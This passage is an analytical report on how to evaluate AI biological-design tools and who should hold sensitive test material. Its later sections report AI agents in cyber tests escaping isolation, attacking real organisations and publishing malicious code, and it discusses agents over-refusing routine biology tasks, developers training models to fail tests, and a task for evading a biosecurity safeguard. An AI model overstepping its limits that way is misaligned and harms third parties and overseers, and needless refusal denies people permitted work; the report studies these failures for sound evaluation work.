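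There is similar evidence for a third model, ESM3, which generates proteins. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that leaving viral proteins out of its training data noticeably reduced its scores on virus-related tests. They conclude that data on human pathogens are probably important to dangerous capabilities, and propose five levels of control on access to such data, with no restrictions on the great majority of biological data. They admit a weakness in the scheme, which assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially important even though several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They want systematic tests in which researchers add or remove particular datasets and see what changes.

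Later training can restore some of the capabilities that developers tried to keep out of a biological model by filtering its training data, although *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering withstood later training better in text models. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a report on an open model needs to identify that version.

### Testing agents with ABC-Bench

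The studies above test a model by itself. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that can write code, use biology software and, for some tasks, search the web. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, the non-profit evaluator. Large AI companies have used the benchmark on their own models before release.

ABC-Bench has three tasks. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a scientist could order and join together. In another, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that does the joining. Both tasks are routine in molecular biology. The third tests whether the agent can get around a biosecurity safeguard, and the researchers did not publish that task's instructions.

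Eight models were run ten times on each task, and their answers were scored by computer, with partial credit. The human baseline came from recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. They could spend up to five hours on a task, received $200 for each one they finished, and were not allowed to use AI. Together they worked for 175 hours.

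| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Getting around a safeguard | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) |

Wherever a model produced a usable score, it beat the median expert, but Liu and colleagues overstate this result by saying that every model did so on all three tasks. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the safeguard task and a fourth refused more than 90% of them, so there is no good measure of what those four could do on it. The researchers had worded the task to hide its purpose, but the models evidently recognised it.

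Liu and colleagues point out that the tasks suit agents because nearly everything in them can be done by writing code. The experts scored low partly because several made programming mistakes, whereas a biologist designing DNA pieces would normally use a dedicated program or work by hand. Nine to 13 experts attempted each task, and their scores varied a lot. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work, but the gap between agents and experts would probably shrink if the experts could use their usual tools.

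ABC-Bench mostly measures what general-purpose models can do with ordinary biology software. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) reports that SecureBio has also built a set of tests called ABLE, which measures how well agents use biological AI models in a protein-design task that could serve good or bad purposes. ABLE is closer than ABC-Bench to testing the combined risk that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

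Refusals need to be tested separately from capabilities, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. An evaluator who measured only refusals of dangerous requests could therefore give a high score to a system that refuses many biology requests, whether or not they are dangerous.

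### When a laboratory has to confirm the result

A computer can check a predicted ranking against existing measurements, but it can't check a new design this way because no one has measured it. In the Evo experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, researchers synthesised nearly 300 of the genomes the models had generated, and 16 of them, about one in 20, produced working viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service. An evaluator who counted plausible-looking designs would have overestimated the models' success many times over. The working viruses were still a real advance, which an evaluator would have missed by dismissing all the designs as speculative.

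Chan and colleagues treat biological design as a series of separate achievements. Predicting what a protein does is easier than designing one that works, and designing a working protein is a much smaller achievement than designing a working organism. To cause a serious outbreak, an organism would need further traits, including the ability to spread. An evaluator should say which of these achievements a test covers, since a tool that succeeds at one may fail at the next.

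Liu and colleagues tested one of their harmless tasks in the laboratory by having an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write programs for a robot to assemble DNA with a commercial kit. A person sent the model photographs of the equipment, told it what the containers held, and passed on any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning errors until the program ran. A small change in the help a model gets can evidently alter the result, so evaluators need to describe that help precisely.

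Confirming a dangerous capability is harder to justify. Pannu and colleagues warn that making and testing a hazardous design risks accidents, so they want better proxies. It would often be sensible to confirm that the tool works on a harmless protein or virus and accept some uncertainty about whether the ability extends to dangerous ones.

### Deciding what a score means

A score is hard to act on unless someone has decided in advance which scores are too high. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to set thresholds before testing and to link each one to an action, such as restricting access to the model. They give an early example from Anthropic, which appears to have set the threshold for its Claude 3 model at a 25% gain in accuracy on questions relevant to biological weapons, compared with using Google alone.

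Such a threshold makes sense for a chatbot because the alternative is often a search engine. The equivalent for a protein model is much less clear. A rank correlation of 0.4 might be useless to someone who can make only three variants and valuable to someone who can screen thousands. Berke and colleagues have proposed capability thresholds for biological tools, but evaluators would still need to connect those capabilities to particular test scores.

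Evaluators also need to be careful about assuming that a digital result applies to physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to general-purpose models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on computers, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results can be right, because someone who has a good design may still lack the practical skill to make it. A high design score therefore doesn't by itself show that the tool would help a novice cause harm.

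### The Global Risk Index

More than a thousand tools are in circulation, so an evaluator has to choose which ones to put through these tests. The most systematic attempt to choose is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The ratings described earlier, which cover 57 leading tools, come from this index.

The researchers searched the scientific literature, asked experts for suggestions and looked for tools in areas they had missed. Chan and colleagues report a total of 1,107 tools, while a later presentation by Zakaria of RAND Europe gives 1,131. The researchers narrowed these to 367 that might have leading capabilities, then assessed 57 of those in detail. They sorted the tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. Each tool's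 rating combined its potential for misuse with its maturity and availability.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools surveyed | 1,107 (1,131 in the later presentation) |
| Tools assessed in detail | 57 |
| Share rated highest risk | 23% (13 tools) |
| Share of assessed tools with at least one open component | 82.5% |
| Share of highest-risk tools that are fully open source | 61.5% (8 of 13) |

The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Developers apparently did not restrict access to riskier tools more than to others, although the study could have missed a weak correlation because it included so few tools.

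The researchers picked the 57 tools from the most capable ones and chose them to cover a variety of tasks and types, so the 23% figure can't be applied to the other thousand or so biological tools. The 13 tools with the highest rating are probably not a complete list, because some of the 310 shortlisted tools that the researchers didn't assess may also deserve that rating.

The Index is also a risk assessment, not an evaluation in the sense used here. The researchers rated tools by what was known about them, and Zakaria presents the results as a way to decide which tools need deeper testing. RAND Europe now recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools.

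An outside group would have trouble following that advice because the published Index does not name the assessed tools (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). RAND plans to replace the Index with a continuously updated service, the Risk Index Observatory, which will publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users. If that happens, officials running a government sandbox would start with a better idea of what to test than most private evaluators. Tool developers would get a calculator for assessing their own models, though RAND stresses that the results would not certify a model as safe.

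### Is it practical to test so many tools?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has argued against starting with evaluations. Its paper *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, advised the British government to begin with scientific literature and expert judgement. Sophie Rose and Richard Moulange, two of the paper's four authors, also wrote the memo proposing the Department of Energy sandbox.

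Their main objection is that the tools are too varied. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins can't be applied to a tool that assembles genomes, because that tool doesn't design proteins. Each kind of tool takes different inputs and needs a different expert to operate it. They think designing suitable evaluations for the whole range would probably be impractical in the near term.

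Testing only the riskiest tools would be more manageable, but Smith and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify them. The size of the developer and the amount of computing are poor guides to risk. Smith and colleagues also thought that experts didn't understand the routes to a biological weapon well enough to say which steps were hardest, and so which tools would help an attacker most. A literature review costs less than testing and can cover many more tools. If the review showed that a group of tools was risky but left important questions open, experts could red-team those tools and then build automated tests from the results.

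The memo and this advice are partly compatible. The memo called for a long-term programme, which can develop tests that would be impractical to produce quickly. But Smith and colleagues are much more doubtful than the memo, saying it is unclear whether evaluating biological tools will be valuable or advisable at all. If they are right about the order of work, a sandbox should start with a short list of tools chosen by reviewers rather than try to cover the field.

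A literature review can cover only what someone has already studied. Few developers of biological tools have published any assessment of misuse, and scientific papers normally describe what a model is useful for. Reviewers can infer from such a paper that a tool might be dangerous, but they can't easily learn whether it performs well on the trait relevant to misuse. The results on immune escape show that a tool's general performance is a poor guide to this.

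Work in 2025 and 2026 has also weakened the practical objection. The Index is essentially the review that Smith and colleagues wanted, and their organisation helped produce it. It narrowed more than a thousand tools to 13 priorities. Testing those 13 thoroughly would be expensive but realistic for a government or a well-funded private group.

Evaluators can also now reuse more of their work. Wei and colleagues released a framework for genome models, and *ViroBench* (2026) applies one set of viral genomics tasks to many models that read DNA, including at least eight versions of Evo. Neither would help test a tool that simulates experiments or designs small molecules. Evaluators still need different kinds of tests, but roughly one set for each family of tools rather than one for each tool.

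Agents may reduce the need for a specialist operator. Moulange told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he now expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will use a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. The same agents could help an evaluator run tests on many tools. They aren't reliable enough yet to do this unsupervised, since most of the agents RAND tested could not operate even two tools correctly every time. An agent's mistake could also make a dangerous tool look harmless.

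The objection therefore still holds against testing every tool, but it no longer justifies delaying tests of the 13 that the Index rated highest. Two of Smith and colleagues' other points have held up better. Experts still disagree about which steps matter most to an attacker, so any short list could leave out tools that should be tested. An evaluation can also create risk, because a test that closely follows a step in making a weapon gives information about how to carry out that step.

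## Is sensitive test content safer in government hands?

Moulange and Rose's case for a government sandbox depends on the claim that third-party evaluators would find it harder to keep dangerous tests secret. This is probably true for a small part of the material, because the government can imprison people for leaking and holds weapons information that it doesn't share with private biologists. But most of what goes into a test of a biological tool is less sensitive, and private organisations have workable ways to protect it. Governments have also had serious security failures.

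### What needs protecting, and from whom

| What needs protecting | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous test items and data | Questions with an answer key; measurements of how mutations change a virus | Someone uses them to cause harm, or a model trains on them |
| Hazardous results | The finding that a particular tool predicts immune escape well | An attacker learns which tool to use |
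| The developer's trade secrets | Model weights, unpublished code, private training data | A rival copies the model, or an attacker obtains a dangerous one |

An answer key may help an attacker more than the scientific papers behind it, because experts have already picked out what works. Results can be dangerous even when the questions are harmless. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 52 general-purpose models refuse dangerous biology requests, and found one topic that most of the models answered every time. That topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. The researchers, who work at SecureBio, did not name the topic, but they did rank the models by how often they refuse. The ranking puts pressure on developers, but an attacker can also use it to choose which model to try first.

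The other harm is that a model may train on the test, by accident or because its developer wants a better score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models. After such a leak, a score no longer shows how the model handles new problems. In a test for dangerous capabilities, accidental training would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who wanted its model to look safe could instead train it to fail or refuse those questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with Volkswagen's software, which detected official emissions tests and ran the cars' pollution controls properly only during them.

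Evaluators have to keep test material from almost everyone to prevent misuse, but mainly from developers to prevent training on the test. A government facility often has no special advantage in keeping it from developers. Evaluators can run an open-weight tool on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions, and such a tool has few trade secrets left to protect. Many tests of biological tools also consist of published laboratory measurements, which nobody can keep secret. Closed tools and test material that would give an attacker something new need more care.

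### What the government can offer

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much its release could damage national security. Staff need a background investigation before they can see it, and a work-related reason to see each item. They handle the most sensitive material in specially built rooms, on computers with no connection to the public internet. People who leak classified information can go to prison. A private evaluator can dismiss an employee who leaks, or sue a partner who breaks a non-disclosure agreement, but a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to someone planning an attack or working for a foreign intelligence service.

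Federal law also protects developers' trade secrets. Government employees commit a crime if they disclose them without authorisation, and agencies can withhold them from Freedom of Information Act requests. But the Act makes government custody less secure in one respect, because it applies to federal agencies and not to private evaluators. If someone requests unclassified test material, an agency has to justify withholding it, while a non-profit can ignore the request.

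Private organisations can also join the classified system. Thousands of American companies, including the operators of the nuclear weapons laboratories, hold clearances for their premises and staff to do secret work under contract. A cleared non-profit could therefore offer much the same legal protection as a national laboratory, so secrecy depends on whether an organisation is cleared. Most groups that now test AI for biological risk probably lack such clearances, so Moulange and Rose's comparison partly holds in practice. The government could change this by sponsoring a few of these groups for clearance.

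### Nuclear weapons information and biology

Classification is most powerful for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A person who passes it on intending to harm the United States can face life in prison.

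Even this law doesn't always keep information secret. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

No comparable law covers biology. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they can't classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. An agency could therefore classify its own test questions and results, but usually not the university research behind them. US rules on dangerous pathogens restrict who may possess samples, but not who may read their genomes. In 2005, for example, scientists published the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people.

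This openness weakens the case for secret tests. Keeping a question secret protects very little if the facts it covers are already in a journal. In *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the riskiest data, but that nobody should post it for anonymous download.

Some biological information still deserves strict protection. Governments have records from old weapons programmes and intelligence about current ones. A well-chosen collection of published facts may also be dangerous, because it saves an attacker the work of finding and checking them. And a thorough test of a biological tool could produce unpublished information, such as a working design for a more dangerous protein. The argument for government custody is strongest for these new results, which an agency can classify if it runs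 or pays for the test.

### How secret knowledge shaped a nuclear classifier

A government can sometimes use secret knowledge in a test without revealing it. The best-documented example is the testing of Anthropic's model Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude in April 2024. They worked in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had operated in one before.

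In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear technology as concerning or harmless. Anthropic describes how they built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
2. Using what they learned, they wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
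3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, both concerning and harmless.
5. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
6. Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the check.

NNSA therefore never had to hand over its weapons knowledge, and Anthropic never had to hand over its users' conversations.

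In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if roughly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4% even though the test produced no false alarms. Real conversations about nuclear subjects are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

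The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

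A similar division of work could be useful for biological tools. An agency might hold secret measurements of a dangerous trait, look for a harmless proxy task whose results predict them well, and release only the proxy and the score that should cause concern. Private evaluators could then run the test without seeing the measurements. This would address the difficulty that checking a proxy may require sensitive data.

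But the method depends on the government knowing something important that outsiders don't. That is true of nuclear weapons, but much of the best knowledge about viruses and proteins is in universities and companies. The classifier also works on text, which often shows a user's purpose. A protein sequence may give no such clue, so a government list of warning signs would be harder to write. And no one outside the classified system, including Anthropic, can tell whether NNSA left out an important sign because it would have revealed too much.

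### How private organisations protect their tests

Businesses often trust outsiders with their secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite financial auditors and the penetration testers whom companies pay to break into their computer systems. They suggest that part of an AI audit team could view the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This protects the developer's secrets well enough, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that such arrangements usually do little to protect the evaluator's.

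SecureBio has more experience than most in protecting biological tests. With the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, it built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the original 322 questions. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored 43.8% on the test.

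SecureBio has limited the damage a leak could do by controlling what goes into the test. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer reports its own model's scores, describes it as excluding explicitly hazardous material. Someone who stole it would get hard troubleshooting problems, some of them useful to an attacker, but no recipe for a weapon. But the test measures skills close to the dangerous ones, so evaluators must judge how much a good score reveals about the dangerous skills themselves. A leak of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would probably matter more, because its 100 questions concern pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

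SecureBio also publishes the rules it follows when it tests a company's model:

- It keeps some tasks entirely to itself. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on these, it has probably trained on the shared ones.
- It puts unusual strings of text, called canary strings, into its files. If a string appears online, SecureBio knows that the test has leaked.
- It doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests.
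- It reports overall scores, so that developers can't work out which questions their model got wrong.
- It forbids companies to train on any part of its tests.

Most of these rules are meant to stop models from training on the test, and they seem well designed for that, but they would do less to prevent theft or espionage. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract, but the published rules don't mention background checks or isolated computers. This level of protection seems reasonable for test material that excludes the most dangerous details, but it would be inadequate for a collection of working designs.

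### Tiered access to dangerous data

A private organisation may also have to share sensitive material with other scientists. The US government struggled to do this in 2011, when its biosecurity advisory board recommended removing details from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Nobody could quickly set up a way to give the full papers only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

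Microsoft faced a similar problem with a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Its researchers had used AI protein-design tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as the toxin ricin, on a computer. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, and the software did not flag some of the redesigned ones. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the weakness and develop fixes. They published only after the fixes were in wide use.

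The full data and code could still help someone look for other gaps, so Microsoft gave control of them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

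Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely, whereas many government programmes depend on Congress to renew their budgets. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted the work published in full so that others could reproduce and extend it. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes open discussion and independent replication as "the lifeblood of science". Tiered access is a compromise that lets qualified scientists check the work, though each of them might leak it. Neither IBBIS nor SecureBio appears to have had a public leak of dangerous material, but both arrangements are new and outsiders might not hear of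 a theft.

### Testing a model when both sides have secrets

When a closed model is tested, the evaluator wants to hide the test from the developer, and the developer wants to hide the model from the evaluator. Neither a security clearance nor a contract completely solves this conflict, which Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem. In their definition, P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs information that the other wants to withhold.

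Outside evaluators currently tend to send questions to a closed model through an online service that the developer runs. The developer keeps the model's weights but could record every question. Some companies promise certain customers not to keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They note that the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

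A government could solve this by obtaining a copy of the model and testing it in a sandbox, if the developer trusted the government with the weights. Another solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read them. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave that works roughly as follows:

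1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a suitable computer from a cloud company.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
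5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs it only when both approve.
6. The enclave releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and then shuts down.

If either side hides a few lines of code to protect trade secrets, software can check that those lines use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

In a modest first trial in 2024, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and UK AISI supplied code for testing it with public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took under two hours once everything was in place. Both the model and the questions were public, so no secrets were at risk.

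Trask and colleagues then tried the idea on a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private questions from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered biological and chemical weapons among other hazards, and no model had been exposed to them before. The non-profit AVERI handled the encrypted questions and judged the answers. In a separate test of the same model, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions.

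An enclave protects both sides only if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company don't work together to break it. That assumption was weaker than usual in this trial because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and signed the report that verified the software. Some of Google's code was also proprietary, and the team found it too difficult to replace or check all of it. AVERI knew about these weaknesses and accepted them. The trial gave AVERI much better protection than Google's ordinary service would have, but AVERI still had to trust Google.

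Running a model in an enclave requires less than 5% more computing. Arranging the legal agreements and reviewing the code are harder, according to Trask and colleagues. They have not yet extended the method to models that need many machines. This limit should matter less for biological tools, most of which are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

Enclaves weaken the argument that secret tests require a government evaluator. An agency could put questions derived from classified information into an enclave and let a private organisation run them on a company's closed tool, though security officials would first have to accept the hardware. But someone still has to read the results, and the enclave can't protect any dangerous design in them once a person has taken it out.

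### Leaks and escapes

Governments have let dangerous material out despite their rules. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, and the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had authorised access to anthrax, and background checks and locked rooms are much less effective against such a person. The case involved a physical sample, which is harder to copy than a file.

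Clearances haven't reliably prevented leaks of information either. In 2013 Edward Snowden copied a huge number of classified documents at the National Security Agency and gave many of them to journalists. He worked for a private contractor in a government facility, as most national laboratory scientists do, so it is hard to say whether his case counts against public or private custody.

The classified computers may also be less secure than their users thought. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a US official's account of tests in which the AI model found such weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into almost all of the classified systems "in hours", attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US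 systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this was a deliberate security exercise, not an outside attack. Finding the flaws first gives the government a chance to fix them. Until it does, an attacker with a similar model might be able to reach classified test material.

UK AISI had a different kind of failure in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unauthorised actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst, an agent tried to put malicious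 code into an open-source software project. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

Human error contributed to the incident. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. Staff had also assumed they didn't need to tell the agents not to deceive people.

Private testing had similar failures that month. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests Anthropic meant to isolate. One model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem.

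These escapes matter for a biological sandbox because its main purpose is isolation. The public institute contained agents no better than the private developers did, but all of them were running cybersecurity tests, which are unusually likely to lead to escapes. In biological testing, the risk arises when evaluators test an agent that operates a protein model, since the protein model can't attack a website by itself. Evaluators can reduce the risk by cutting the internet connection and giving the agent local copies of the software it needs.

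The clearest documented leak from a third party happened in April 2026, when members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic was keeping from the public. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report, they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the group also guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it had no sign that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

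This incident supports Moulange and Rose's worry that outside evaluators create more opportunities for unauthorised access. But the group gained access to a developer's model, not to dangerous test questions or results. It used an insider's login, a weakness that a government programme could also have.

The failures undermine the claim that government custody guarantees security, but they don't show that either sector is safer overall. Governments have kept far more secrets for far longer, so they have had more opportunities to lose them, and leaks from classified programmes may remain secret. A government can impose stronger penalties and provide better facilities, but its protection still depends on who has access and how carefully they set up each test.

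### What secrecy costs

Secret results are hard to check. Because Liu and colleagues published their ABC-Bench scores, readers can see where the team overstated the results, but can't judge whether the withheld safeguard task was fair. In a fully classified evaluation, outsiders could check neither the results nor the tasks, and a mistaken finding that a tool was dangerous or safe might stand for years.

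Developers also need to know what to fix. If an agency told a university group only that its protein model had failed a classified test, the group couldn't tell whether to remove some training data, restrict one function or withdraw the whole model. Many AI and biology laboratories employ foreign scientists who normally can't get a US clearance, so an agency often couldn't solve this by getting the developers cleared. The agency would need to describe the problem in unclassified terms specific enough to act on, much as NNSA did with its list of warning signs.

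Keeping a test secret from a model's developer can make the test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's reaction to the final report of an early outside evaluation of one of its models. The company realised that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think that losing some of this help may be worth it for independence. Giving evaluators more information about the model would make up for part of the lost help without revealing the test.

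Evaluators can withhold less. Bucknall and colleagues suggest matching the secrecy of each evaluation to the sensitivity of its content. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's leaders and, in some cases, to regulators. SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. Government testers can be open too. In October 2026, UK AISI published its findings on the strengths and weaknesses of filtering the training data of open-weight protein models.

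A classified facility would tend to become less open over time, because officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for releasing too much but are rarely punished for withholding too much. If the Department of Energy builds a sandbox, it could counter this by treating test material as unclassified unless someone gives a specific reason to restrict it, and by setting a date to review each restriction.

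## Who has the expertise, laboratories and staff?

No single organisation has everything needed to test a biological tool thoroughly. The US government probably knows the most about biological weapons and owns some of the right laboratories, but CAISI, its main AI testing body, has only about $10 million a year. Private evaluators have a lot of recent practice testing AI and can work quickly. University groups build most biological tools and often understand them best, though testing for misuse is rarely their job.

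| Tester | Weapons knowledge | Machine-learning skill | Laboratories and computers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Some, with more from other agencies | Strong, but hard to keep | Mostly depend on partners for laboratories | Fast with ready-made tests |
| National laboratories | Strong, partly classified | Good | Strong | Slow in the one published study |
| Private evaluators | Good, mostly unclassified | Strong | Rented computers, some laboratory partners | Fast with ready-made tests |
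| Academic groups | Strong on particular organisms, weaker on weapons | Strong on their own tools | Good, including a few high-containment laboratories | Depends on grants and students |

### Weapons knowledge, laboratories and computers

The US biological weapons programme employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War, according to CSIS. It ended in 1969, so few people now in government can have worked on it. Agencies still have its records, along with intelligence about other countries and the results of defensive research. This material is most useful at the start of a test, when evaluators decide which capabilities would help an attacker.

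Evaluators can do some of this work without classified information. RAND (2024) used none in an early red-teaming study of whether chatbots could help plan a biological attack, and did not require its researchers to have security clearances. The study does not show how much a cleared specialist would have added.

Practical laboratory experience also matters when evaluating these tools. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, judged biological tools harder to use than chatbots but capable of more significant results. It also expected a lack of hands-on knowledge, equipment and materials to limit most users. An evaluator who has never done laboratory work could easily overrate a design that looks good on a screen.

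Work on the most dangerous viruses requires a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. The Department of Energy has none, although its Lawrence Livermore laboratory has a level 3 facility. The Department of Homeland Security owns a level 4 laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, which studies how dangerous particular agents would be as weapons. This is a practical reason for Moulange and Rose's plan to have the two departments run the programme together. Outside the federal government, Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch also have level 4 laboratories. If evaluators use safe proxies, most tests will need only an ordinary laboratory.

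The Department of Energy has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but running a biological model doesn't usually require one. Evo 2, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described in 2025 as the largest biological model, has 40 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on one or two modern data-centre chips that a private evaluator can rent by the hour. A supercomputer would help more with training many modified versions of a model or screening millions of designs.

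### The Los Alamos study

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The study is the best-documented test of AI and biology at a national laboratory. OpenAI (2024) planned to have experts and novices carry out routine tasks, such as putting foreign DNA into cells, growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, as safe stand-ins for more worrying work. GPT-4o would give them spoken help, using camera images of the equipment.

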